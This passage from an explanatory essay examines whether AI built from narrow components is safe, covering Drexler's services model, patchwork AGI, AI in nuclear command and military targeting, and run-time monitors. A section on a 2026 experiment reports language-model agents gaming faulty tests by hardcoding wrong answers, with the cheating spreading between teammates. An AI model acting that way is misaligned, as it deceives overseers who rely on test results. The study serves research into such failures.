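Dividing a system into smaller services also has a drawback that this debate mostly leaves out. Passing a job through fifty services in a row instead of five raises the number of handovers from four to 49. Smaller services may be less likely to contain an ambitious agent, but the extra interfaces create more places for mismatched assumptions and more untested combinations.

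### General models inside narrow services

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares raises a dilemma for Drexler. If developers split intelligence into separate services, either the services will be too weak to do anything important, or one of them will contain a general system. In the second case, developers still have to make that system pursue what people want, which was the problem they hoped to avoid.

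Drexler argues in his report that a translator can have superhuman knowledge of the world and still only translate, and that highly capable systems can check one another if collusion is difficult. He accepts that a service may contain a very capable system, and relies on its bounded task and its surroundings to keep it safe. Soares doubts that those limits would hold where it matters most. They disagree about how much safety a system gains from a narrow task and narrow authority when its abilities are broad.

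Language models have made this a practical question. When Drexler reassessed his report in 2023, he thought its account of how people develop and organize AI had held up well. But he had imagined specialized systems providing specialized services, while in practice a single model could translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions. He concluded that general ability makes it easier to fill specialized roles.

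He was also concerned that language models can imitate people who have goals, even though the models don't need goals to be useful. A model may therefore act like an ambitious agent when someone prompts it to. He concluded that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and that people would probably build them even though services had made them less valuable. He still expected irresponsible or malicious people to be the main threat.

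### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) build on Drexler's idea in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform any task people routinely perform. Most safety research assumes that AGI will arrive as a single system from a single developer, but they argue that it might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with complementary skills, where no agent is generally intelligent alone.

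Their example is a financial report:

1. Agent A receives the request and divides up the work.
2. Agent B searches for market news and company filings.
3. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
4. Agent D writes and runs code to analyze the trends.
5. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

The group can produce a financial analysis that no member could produce alone. This is weak evidence of general intelligence, because financial analysis is one kind of work and a single current agent can search, read filings and run code without help. The example better shows how a group can acquire an ability that nobody would find by testing its members individually.

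The economic argument for a patchwork is stronger. The most capable models cost too much for many routine tasks, so businesses use cheaper specialists and software that sends each request to a suitable one. Shared communication standards let agents from different companies find and use one another. General ability might then accumulate slowly, or arrive suddenly when someone introduces a better coordinating agent. It might go unrecognized for a while, since no developer would have set out to build it. But Kim and colleagues found that groups did worse than single agents on some tasks, so adding agents doesn't reliably increase ability.

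Tomašev and colleagues suggest several signs to monitor. The main one is a network that routinely solves tasks none of its members can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general. Observers could also track the hardest tasks that groups complete, how often new collaborations produce new abilities, and whether some agents form stable clusters that exchange a lot of information. There may be no clear moment when a network becomes general, so trends could be more informative than a single threshold.

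People may also be part of the patchwork. A network might hire a chemist to interpret one test result or a courier to move one package, while AI agents set the objectives and coordinate the work. The researchers would still count this as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense. Adding people to the chain doesn't necessarily add review, because they would be narrow components themselves. The chemist might check the test result carefully without knowing what it would be used for.

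The hypothesis is mainly about general ability. The researchers also suggest that groups of agents might have different motivations from their members, as philosophers have argued about corporations. The financial report gives no sign of this, since the agents in it pursue the goal a client gave them.

### A tipping point in coordination

If general ability can come from coordination between agents, that ability might change even when the agents themselves don't. *Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) offers a mathematical model of how this could happen.

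In the model, agents meet in pairs, and each chooses to go or to defer. If both go, each loses 1 point. If both defer, each gets 3. If one goes and the other defers, the one that goes gets 6 and the other gets 2, an average of 4. Agents that can't tell who should go end up choosing at random and average only 2.5. They could raise that average by 1.5 points by dividing into leaders and followers.

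Each agent has a record of its past choices, which its partners can see imperfectly. The agent whose record looks more like a leader's tends to go, and this choice makes its record look even more like a leader's. Small random differences between agents may therefore grow or fade. The outcome depends on a quantity called the loop gain:

loop gain = persistence of records × agents' ability to read signals × quality of the matching and signals × strength of the convention.

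The differences fade below 1, but above 1 they grow until the population has stable roles that nobody assigned. The booksellers' price rules had a similar threshold.

Suppose the loop gain is 0.6 when a platform pairs agents at random. If the platform pairs likely leaders with likely followers, the gain can rise to as much as 1.2, twice its original value, and roles emerge. No agent has changed, so a developer who tested each one before and after would get the same results. Puelma Touzel concludes that an operator could cause the transition by improving coordination alone, and that tests of individual agents would miss it.

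The model also implies a minimum level of ability. If agents are bad enough at reading signals, even the best matching can't push the gain above 1. This offers some reassurance about very simple components, but the minimum falls when the signals become clearer or the records last longer, and the platform's operator controls both.

An operator might be able to detect the transition before it happens. Below the threshold, the variation between agents' records along a potential role is proportional to 1 / (1 − loop gain), so it is twice its baseline at a gain of 0.5 and ten times its baseline at 0.9. Someone with access to the records could measure this before any roles appeared, provided the change was slow enough. Outsiders would need the operator's cooperation, which the operator has little incentive to provide.

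Puelma Touzel presents this as a mechanism for patchwork AGI, but dividing into leaders and followers is far from general intelligence. The model's agents are a few equations and learn only which of two actions to take. The division also gives the population no goal beyond the points each agent was already seeking. The model does show that organized behavior can depend on a platform's settings, which is a good reason to test the whole group whenever those settings change.

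### Cheating that spreads between agents

There is also experimental evidence that agents can pick up bad behavior from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

Each agent received a programming problem with several tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so every correct program would fail. The instructions prohibited writing code aimed at particular tests and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test. Cheating meant writing code that recognized the faulty test and returned the wrong answer.

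In most experiments, the agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Its behavior depended heavily on what the agents could see of their teammates' work:

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, with only honest work on the shared record | 4% |
| In a team, after seeing an accepted cheat | 94% |
| After seeing an accepted cheat that an audit had reversed | 68% |
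| After seeing a cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

Team members also cheated without an example to copy: 33% did so in the first round, when the shared record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one statement in the team's instructions, that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. The statement accurately described the grading, but many agents apparently treated it as permission to cheat. When single agents saw the same statement, 30 of 68 cheated.

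The accepted label made a large difference even when the cheat was identical, which supports the idea that agents took acceptance as a sign of what the system allowed. A teammate's cheat also showed them a method that worked, which may explain why many copied it even after a reviewer had rejected it. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code still influenced the agents that read it.

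Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent could see the work of six neighbors. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds when honest agents stayed silent, while warnings from honest agents kept it to 12%. On another problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread of cheating depended on the task.

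The effect also depended on the model. A single accepted cheat raised cheating from 9% to 86% with gpt-4.1 and from 17% to 58% with gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

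So for most of the models, a developer who tested one agent alone would have badly underestimated how often it cheated in a team. Each agent was trying to pass the tests it had been given, not pursuing a new collective goal, but its teammates' work affected which methods it would use.

### What this means for components with narrow abilities

All the agents in these experiments were general language models with an assigned role. They had a narrow task and only five tools, but the cheating depended on their ability to read a teammate's code, infer from a label what the system tolerated, and write a new program that exploited the same flaw.

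A pedestrian detector can't read another component's work or interpret an acceptance notice as permission. The fraud classifier in the invented benefits office can learn bad habits if staff retrain it on bad labels, but it can't pick them up overnight from the letter-writing tool. The experiments are therefore not evidence that components with truly narrow abilities will corrupt one another. Limiting ability appears to protect against this kind of failure, but it doesn't protect against mismatched assumptions or feedback loops, which can arise without any intelligence.

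The experiments do show that giving a general model a narrow job doesn't make it a narrow component. Suppose the benefits office replaces its classifier with a language model that also returns a score from 0 to 100. The task, the authority and the system diagram stay the same. But if the new component can read case notes, it might infer that supervisors approve high scores without comment and start to give more of them. Tests of the old classifier would not have measured that risk.

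### How Drexler's forecast has held up

Drexler was largely right about how people would organize AI. Companies sell it as services, developers combine models with search engines and ordinary software, and AI systems help develop other AI systems without any of them rewriting itself. Agents are products, as he expected, but they have become far more central than a reader of his report would have predicted.

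Drexler was less accurate about the components. Ngo expected services with similar needs to merge, which describes the underlying models better, since one general model now fills many roles that Drexler had assigned to specialized systems. The collection therefore has general ability partly because its components already have it.

This weakens some of his reasons for expecting safety. His checks against collusion work best when services differ, but many of today's agents run on the same few models or make similar mistakes. His limits on time, information and permissions can still work with general models, but someone has to set them for each role and enforce them from outside, as Anthropic's misconfigured cybersecurity tests showed.

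## Nuclear command and military targeting

Governments with nuclear weapons rely on a version of the same safety argument. They accept AI for supporting tasks, such as detecting missile launches or sorting intelligence, and promise that people will decide whether to use the weapons. Nobody can reverse a nuclear launch, so any review has to happen before the order goes out.

### How nuclear command works

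Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, equipment and procedures that let a country's leader learn of an attack, choose a response and send orders to the forces. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes the American version as a system of systems and cites estimates of more than 200 separate systems across the Air Force, Navy, Army and other parts of the Defense Department. The Air Force alone owns over 100, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) by Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for using AI to analyze drone footage and other intelligence.

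In a simplified account by Saltini and her coauthors, satellites and radars first detect a possible launch. Decision-support systems then combine the sensor data with intelligence reports to show commanders what is happening. Targeting systems use both to update lists of targets and possible responses. These stages are tightly coupled.

The president has authority over all of American nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), so it has more central control than most systems of systems. But separate organizations with different priorities developed its parts, and most of the parts also serve conventional forces. If an enemy disables a satellite to hinder a conventional campaign, the satellite's owner may think the enemy is preparing a nuclear strike.

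Mishra and Reiner (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that early-warning systems already use rule-based software to identify launches, then pass the information to human operators for validation. They describe the AI tools now entering nuclear command and control as narrow, with specific functions such as monitoring, translation and predicting when equipment will fail. One American tool, Pathfinder, combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors for the command that watches for attacks on North America. Operators previously had to work with data in separate systems and could not see it all together.

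### What governments have promised

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a non-binding agreement that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, gave the Senate a more detailed commitment in March 2025. General Anthony Cotton, its commander at the time, said it would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" and promised that people would be involved in every step essential to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on starting or ending nuclear use.

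Read literally, the word "informing" extends this promise beyond the launch decision to the warning and briefing that precede it. France, Britain and the United States had used nearly the same wording in a 2022 paper for the United Nations, without mentioning AI. Shanahan notes that similar language appeared in a draft of an American declaration on military AI, but the published version doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

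Less is known about other countries. Russian military writers insist on human involvement, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study by the research organization CNA for the US State Department. But Russia also has a retaliation system, Perimetr, which reportedly allows some automated operation. The study found very little about China's plans in authoritative Chinese sources.

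Experts disagree about how far AI has entered these systems. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into NC3 or into formal decision procedures. That same month, Mishra and Reiner described narrow AI tools as already being integrated. Part of the disagreement is probably about definitions, since Mishra and Reiner count rule-based warning software as AI. A year later, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) stated that integration was under way but work on the safeguards for managing it had not started. Much of the detail is secret, so outsiders can't tell how many of the new tools are learned models or what depends on them.

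### An invented warning

In this invented scenario, a country is fighting a conventional war against a neighbor that keeps nuclear and conventional missiles at the same base. One night, a satellite detects heat from several launches there. Four software tools process the warning, and none of them can launch anything.

| Component | What it passes on | What is settled by then |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor classifier | "Nuclear missile launch" | Which explanation of the heat goes forward |
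| Fusion tool | A 91% probability of nuclear attack | Which reports count, and how much |
| Summary writer | "A nuclear attack is likely", with a map | What the leader learns about the evidence |
| Planning tool | Three ways to retaliate, best first | Which choices the leader considers |

The classifier had assigned a 60% probability to nuclear missiles and 40% to conventional ones, but its interface can show only the more likely label.

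The fusion tool combines that label with two other reports. One comes from a model that tracks the neighbor's missile trucks in images from the same satellite. The other is an intelligence assessment that an analyst wrote with a chatbot, based on the truck report. The tool's designers assumed that each kind of report is ten times as likely to appear during a nuclear attack as at other times, and that the reports are independent.

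Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack that night was 1% before any of these reports, which is odds of 1 to 99. If the three reports were independent and each multiplied the odds by 10, the odds would rise to 1,000 to 99, a probability of about 91%. But if the second and third reports only repeated the satellite data, the odds would rise to just 10 to 99, or about 9%.

The summary writer turns 91% into "likely" and leaves out where the reports came from. The planning tool is instructed to rank responses that the forces can carry out before the first warhead lands, so its list doesn't include waiting for ground radar to confirm the attack.

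McDonnell and colleagues estimate that in an attack by intercontinental missiles, a country's leader would have roughly 30 minutes before warheads began to detonate, and that forces would need 5 to 15 of those minutes to execute an order. If the invented country reserves 15 minutes for that, and its tools and staff take seven to describe the attack and get everyone on the line, the leader has eight minutes left. Missiles from a nearby submarine could arrive much sooner.

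The leader can refuse every option but doesn't know that there is a 40% chance the missiles are conventional, or that all three reports depend on one satellite. In these eight minutes, the leader can review the choice of response but can hardly review the finding that a nuclear attack is under way. The designers' assumptions have largely determined that finding.

No public evidence shows that any country has connected such tools in this way. A real warning system would probably have people and separate sensors at several of these steps. Each error in the example resembles one that engineers have seen elsewhere, but the idea that they would occur together in a nuclear crisis is an extrapolation.

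### A review point in the middle of the chain

Keating (2026) writes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that people usually have Stanislav Petrov in mind when they talk about human control. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system detected an apparent American missile launch. Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm and did not report it to his superiors as an attack. He later explained that the computer showed only a handful of missiles, and he expected a real first strike to involve many more.

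Petrov worked between the sensors and the leaders who would decide whether to launch, and he had a reason for doubt that did not come from the computer. A government could automate his job and still truthfully promise that a person would make the launch decision.

The case is also evidence against blaming AI alone. The false alarm came from Soviet technology of the early 1980s, and the United States and Russia had many near misses before anyone used modern machine learning.

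### Influence from outside the nuclear system

Shanahan thinks the promise about launch decisions distracts from a harder problem. Governments can prohibit automated launches fairly easily, but AI may still influence what leaders believe. He describes four ways this could happen.

Errors may spread through connected systems inside nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and automation bias can make people less likely to catch them. AI in neighboring systems, such as conventional sensors and intelligence networks, may affect nuclear decisions without the decision-makers knowing. Staff may use language models for ordinary analysis that later becomes part of a nuclear assessment. AI agents may eventually act across several networks, which would make their effects harder to predict.

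Cotton, who favored using more AI, also called for research on the cascading effects of AI models in nuclear decision-making. So both men take the risk of interactions seriously, though neither wants to keep AI out of nuclear forces entirely.

Shanahan recommends that officials disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. He also wants studies of how AI affects every system that could influence a nuclear decision. He concedes that no current simulation can capture the whole of NC3 in a real crisis, and that exercises and war games are necessary but won't be enough.

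A case made public a year later closely resembles his concern about language models. During the war with Iran in 2026, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because intelligence indicated it was carrying nuclear weapons components. The operation was stopped after officials found that a chatbot used by an analyst had misidentified the cargo, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), which relays a CNN report based on four anonymous sources. One source called the intelligence "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". Keating adds that military planes were already in the air.

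The chatbot's mistake nearly caused a confrontation between two nuclear powers, even though its task was presumably narrow. It had no connection to nuclear command, so a rule that keeps AI away from launch decisions would not have applied to it.

The case is also evidence that review can work, since somebody caught the error in time. It is not known how they caught it or how the analyst had used the chatbot. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now studies war games at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers failed to question their sources long before AI. In her view, AI makes it easier to feel confident and harder to see where the information came from. The boarding plan involved no nuclear weapons, so the claim that the incident could have ended in nuclear war is an extrapolation.

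### How AI could raise or lower the risk

McDonnell and colleagues found that AI could raise or lower nuclear risk. They reviewed earlier research, imagined American, Russian and Chinese forces around 2035, and held two one-day workshops with experts to discuss how these forces might interact. The study therefore identifies possible mechanisms but doesn't measure how likely they are.

One of its examples closely resembles the invented warning. A tool that monitors an enemy's nuclear forces gives too much weight to a routine movement. Its output goes into an early-warning tool, and a leader may then use nuclear weapons because of a misunderstanding.

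Another example involves two systems that might each seem sensible. If an attack kills senior leaders, one system passes launch authority to the highest surviving official who can still communicate with the forces. The other sends launch orders automatically. If the first wrongly concludes that the leaders are dead, the second leaves little time to stop an unauthorized order.

According to the study, developers have plenty of peacetime data but very little from crises and wars. A model may learn that a massive cyberattack justifies a nuclear response. But in a war that has already killed thousands, an enemy that switches from missiles to cyberattacks may be trying to de-escalate.

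However, AI could also give leaders more time. Better monitoring might reveal preparations for an attack earlier. In the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, at least 36 hours passed between an American aircraft photographing Soviet forces in Cuba and senior officials learning what the pictures showed. AI could also help missiles and communications survive an attack, which would reduce the pressure on leaders to use their weapons before losing them. AI tools might warn that an adversary could mistake a routine exercise for an attack.

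Faster communications could lower or raise the risk of a mistaken attack. If software cuts the time for carrying out an order from 15 minutes to ten, a leader can spend the extra five minutes checking whether the warning is real. But the same software leaves less time to cancel a mistaken order. Rival governments may also use their own faster tools to attack more quickly, which would leave every side less time to decide.

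The most reassuring uses of AI are therefore those that make it safer to wait. A leader whose forces will survive an attack can take time to question a warning, whatever tool produced it. However, the study also notes that AI could help an enemy find those forces, which would make waiting more dangerous.

### Reported targeting tools in Gaza

Nobody has observed AI in a real decision to use nuclear weapons. The closest observed cases are in conventional warfare, where armed forces use software to help choose targets.

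Reports from the war in Gaza describe a chain of separate Israeli tools. The Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported that a system called Lavender flagged people as suspected militants, while another, called Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when those people had gone home. Reports from before the war said that a third, Fire Factory, calculated the munitions for approved targets and proposed a schedule of strikes. If these accounts are right, each tool had a narrow job and people approved the attacks.

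Keating writes that, according to +972, soldiers often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender's decisions, although the system was wrong up to 10% of the time. The outlet's sources said they spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly checking that the target was a man. At that speed, an officer could approve 180 names an hour, and about 18 of them would be wrong at a 10% error rate. Checking someone's sex would rarely reveal that the person was not a militant, so even a careful officer would have missed most of those errors.

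The Israeli military denies using AI to identify militants. It describes Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources and says analysts must examine each target independently. Reports to the contrary rely largely on anonymous soldiers, while the military has an interest in defending its conduct. Records of what analysts looked at, and for how long, would settle much of the dispute.

### The strike on a school in Minab

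The United States used AI on a larger scale when it and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. American forces relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. In a conversation published by the Carnegie Endowment, the journalist Katrina Manson explains that the program began with a narrow task, using computer vision to classify objects in drone footage, and that one of its leaders pushed to expand it into something close to an "everything app" with a digital map of the whole battlefield.

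*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. The first day's figure averages one target every 86 seconds. Many people worked in parallel, and staff could have prepared some of the strikes in advance, so this average doesn't measure how long anyone spent on each target. But Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators had an "exceedingly small" amount of time to check the intelligence.

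One of the strikes on the first day hit an elementary school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. Other reports give somewhat different totals. The building had once been part of an Iranian naval facility, and the official target database still listed it that way.

An American analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times investigation. The tool had no link to the target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but no one updated the database, which dated from the 1980s and still relied heavily on manual entry. Its replacement was years behind schedule.

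This was an old kind of interface failure, in which somebody had the correct information but the people who needed it were using a different system. Any tool that relied on the target database, with or without AI, would have received the wrong description of the building.

In a more serious charge, three sources told CNN (2026) that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date, and approved strikes anyway, including the one on the school. Both accounts can be true, because a warning that a file is old doesn't show that the building is now a school. But if the sources are right, the warnings gave reviewers a reason to look for the information that the missing note would have provided.

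### Who or what was responsible

It is still unclear how much AI contributed to the Minab school strike. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site, but retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision. Sources who spoke to Albergotti for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) blamed people. The Pentagon has not published its own investigation.

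These positions are less opposed than they look, because a person may have made the final decision after Maven recommended a target from a database that people had failed to update. To establish whether the person who approved the strike also reviewed it, investigators would have to find out what that person saw, how long they had, and whether they could have delayed the attack. American procedures include an optional step, called target vetting, in which staff check whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. It is not publicly known whether anyone did this for the school. Shanahan told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

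The Pentagon and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. The platform can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether civilians use a building. AI may therefore also reduce this kind of error, but Maven can't correct the official databases, and an outdated entry may remain there for other users. Pentagon officials emphasize that Maven doesn't select targets on its own and that human commanders decide on strikes, which is almost word for word the fourth premise of the safety argument.

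There is little evidence so far that these tools reduce harm to civilians. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined early American use of military AI in Somalia and found no sign that it made civilians safer. Civilian harm increased when the technology arrived, but many other things affect casualties, so this doesn't show that AI caused it.

Officers approve thousands of conventional strikes, which encourages routine approval, while a nuclear decision would be extraordinary and would involve a country's most senior people. They might be far more skeptical than an officer with a long list of targets. But conventional forces can study the results of their strikes and improve. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm who co-wrote the CNA study, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the answer afterward. Nuclear planners have no comparable record to learn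 from. The Minab case is evidence that false information can get through several reviews, but it doesn't show how often that would happen with a nuclear warning.

### Keeping AI out of nuclear command

Leveson, the safety engineer who analyzed the accidental firing of a live Navy missile, would exclude AI from nuclear command. This fits her view that accidents often come from unforeseen interactions between parts that each work correctly. Learned components are also hard to specify, and engineers can't test them in a real nuclear war.

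A rule that excludes learned models is also easier to state than one that requires meaningful review. An inspector with full access could look for learned models in a warning system, but it is much harder to establish whether a general would have noticed an error under pressure.

The main weakness of excluding AI from nuclear systems is that the ban doesn't cover AI outside them, such as the chatbot in the Chinese ship case and many of the sensors and intelligence tools that worry Shanahan. Extending the ban to everything that might influence a leader would make it cover much of the armed forces. Exclusion would also rule out uses that could give leaders more time. Shanahan would consider outright prohibitions where studies show that the combined effects of AI are too dangerous, but he sees clear value in some other uses, such as weapon safety and security.

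### A numerical limit on accidental launch

Another proposal is to set a numerical limit on the probability of an accidental launch, instead of requiring only that a person be in the loop. Governments already regulate other dangerous technologies partly this way. The limit would apply to the whole system, so officials could not meet it by adding a person who approves everything. It would also permit AI wherever AI makes an accident less likely.

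Proving that a system meets the limit is difficult. Suppose a government sets the limit at one chance in a million per year. No country has launched a nuclear weapon by accident in about 80 years. If the annual probability had been constant, that record would only show with 95% confidence that it was below about 3.7%. Demonstrating the limit directly would take about three million years without an accident.

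Engineers would therefore have to calculate the probability from the parts. Suppose one false warning occurs each year and three safeguards each fail to stop one false warning in a hundred. If the failures are independent, the chance of an accidental launch is one in a million per year. If all three safeguards rely on the same satellite and fail together, the chance is one in a hundred, or 10,000 times as high. The result depends on the assumption of independence, which failed in the invented warning. The attempt could still be useful because engineers would have to write down what each safeguard depends on.

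Governments would also need to define "accidental". McDonnell and colleagues distinguish accidental or unauthorized launches from deliberate decisions based on false beliefs. In the invented example, the leader would order the launch deliberately, using working equipment, so a limit that covered only technical accidents would not apply.

### More AI under human authority

In 2025, US Strategic Command's position was to keep integrating AI while leaving people in authority. Its supporters can argue that rival countries are developing the same tools, and that leaders need help because they receive more data than their staff can read. Much of the equipment dates from the Cold War and needs replacing anyway. An old system with fewer connections isn't necessarily safer, as the Soviet false alarm and the outdated target database show.

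But the position depends on what human authority requires in practice. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that countries must turn the broad principle into operational safeguards for human launch authority to be meaningful. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed country to carry out new reviews of how its systems could fail, taking AI into account.

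Strategic Command promises human involvement both in informing the president and in carrying out orders, and that wording could support a demanding standard. But in the Chinese ship case, a human analyst was involved in producing the false report. Having a person at each step helps only if that person can find out where a claim came from and check it against something else. Shanahan's disclosure rule would meet the first condition, because officials would know that a chatbot had contributed to an assessment. They would still need a separate source of information and enough time to consult it.

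## Designs and rules that keep a chain open to review

Defenders of narrow components have a better argument than the four premises. Engineers can design a system's architecture, the way its parts fit together, so that a learned component can go wrong without hurting anyone. Bye's separate shutdown system for nuclear plants works this way, and aircraft engineers already use the same idea.

### Run-time assurance

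In run-time assurance, engineers add a monitor that checks a system while it operates and overrides it when necessary. A well-known example is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s. It pairs a complex controller, which performs well but nobody can fully verify, with a simple one that engineers can verify.

1. Before the system runs, engineers work out its recoverable region. This is the set of states from which the simple controller can still keep the system safe.
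2. During operation, the complex controller proposes an action.
3. The monitor calculates the worst state the system could reach before the next check.
4. If that state is inside the recoverable region, the complex controller acts.
5. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over, at least until the system is well inside the region again.

Suppose a learned controller drives a warehouse cart toward a wall. It can accelerate the cart at up to a = 3 meters per second squared, the brakes slow it at b = 5 meters per second squared, and the monitor checks every T = 0.1 seconds. At speed v, the learned controller stays in charge only if the distance to the wall is more than

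vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)² / 2b.

The terms before the fraction give the distance the cart could cover before the next check. The fraction is its stopping distance from the speed it could have reached by then. At 10 meters per second, the total is about 11.6 meters, so the learned controller can choose any acceleration within its limit when the wall is 12 meters away, but the monitor applies the brakes when the wall is 11.5 meters away.

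Nobody needs to understand how the learned controller makes its choices. If the controller is bad, the cart will brake too often, but it won't hit the wall as long as the brakes work and the monitor has the right speed and distance. The monitor limits the controller's authority, so this protection holds even if the controller's abilities are broad.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example from aviation. Its flight computers had a sophisticated controller designed for that aircraft and a simpler one based on the older 747's. The F-16 fighter has a related system to prevent crashes into the ground, in which the component that nobody can verify is the pilot, who may have passed out. Its software compares the predicted flight path with a map of the terrain. If the pilot is about to run out of room to recover, the software rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and then returns control. The US Air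 Force has used the system since 2014 and credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

### What a monitor has to measure

The Simplex architecture needs a safe region that the monitor can measure reliably and a fallback that is safe throughout that region. A cart near a wall meets both requirements, but a car in traffic may not, because its monitor may have to rely on learned components to detect what is around the car.

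The National Academies describe a driver-assistance system meant to operate only on freeways, in daylight and in good weather. The car can use satellite positioning to check that it is on a freeway, but it needs computer vision to check for fog. If the vision model makes mistakes, the monitor that checks these conditions will too. If there is fog on 500 of 10,000 trips and the model misses it one time in ten, the system will operate in fog on 50 trips.

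A learned monitor may also miss things its training didn't cover. A network trained to distinguish cars from trucks learns only the features that separate them, so it may not detect that a strange vehicle differs from both in some other way.

Engineers can partly allow for this by making the system more cautious when it is uncertain. If a car's cameras can't identify an object 100 meters ahead, the car can slow down and move closer, which may let the cameras identify it.

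In the invented benefits office, a monitor has no simple measurement to check, such as distance to a wall. Stopping a payment is wrong if the claimant is still entitled to it, and the whole chain is supposed to help determine whether she is. A monitor that could determine this reliably would make the rest of the chain unnecessary.

The office also has no perfectly safe fallback. If it keeps paying someone who isn't entitled, she may later have to repay the money. But most people can cope with a modest debt more easily than with a sudden loss of income, so continuing to pay is usually the better default.

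The office can still monitor something simpler than entitlement, such as whether a caseworker has opened the file, and keep paying until one has. But any overpayments continue during the wait. If 1,000 cases wait two months and a quarter of those claimants are being overpaid by $100 a month, the office overpays by $50,000, some of which it can recover.

An estimate that a nuclear attack is under way is a much worse candidate for run-time assurance, because no simple instrument can check whether it is true, and neither waiting nor retaliating is a reliably safe fallback.

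### Finding the missing review point

Engineers can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson developed with John Thomas, to find where a chain needs safeguards. Analysts begin with the harm they want to prevent and work back to the interactions that could cause it. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) describe its four steps in *From Silos to Systems*.

Analysts first identify losses and hazards. A loss is harm to something a stakeholder values, and a hazard is a system state that could lead to a loss. They also draw a boundary around the parts that people on the project can control. When a construction company repairs a roof, for example, a worker's death is a loss and an unprotected edge is a hazard. That roof is inside the boundary because the company can put a fence on it, while the neighbor's roof is outside.

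Next, they draw the control structure, which shows each controller (a person, an organization or a piece of software) and what it controls. Controllers send control actions to what they control and receive feedback from it. Each controller has a process model, its picture of the situation, and an accident can happen when that picture is wrong.

The analysts then look for unsafe control actions, which would lead to a hazard in a particular context. These can include omissions and actions taken at the wrong time. Finally, the analysts write loss scenarios that explain how each unsafe action could happen, and turn the scenarios into safety requirements.

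The benefits office might get the following results:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Loss | An eligible claimant can't pay the rent |
| Hazard | A payment stops while the claimant is still entitled to it |
| Control structure | The 21-day clock controls the payment, and its only feedback is the claimant's reply |
| Unsafe control action | The clock stops the payment when the claimant has not seen the letter |
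| Loss scenario | The letter goes to an old address, and the software treats silence as having no explanation |
| Requirement | No payment stops until a caseworker has read the file and tried another way to reach the claimant |

The diagram would make the missing review point fairly obvious. Caseworkers can affect the payment before day 22 only if a reply arrives, so when nobody answers, no line runs from them to the clock. Testing the clock alone would not reveal this gap, because the clock counts to 21 correctly.

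Analysts would also ask what happens if the office fails to stop a payment, stops it too early, or leaves it stopped too long. If the office never stops an overpayment, the claimant's debt grows. During a postal strike, stopping a payment after 21 days may be too early. After a caseworker accepts an explanation, the payment might remain stopped because nobody updated the payment software. The diagram would also show that the director gets no feedback from the people who lost money.

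### STPA on real AI systems

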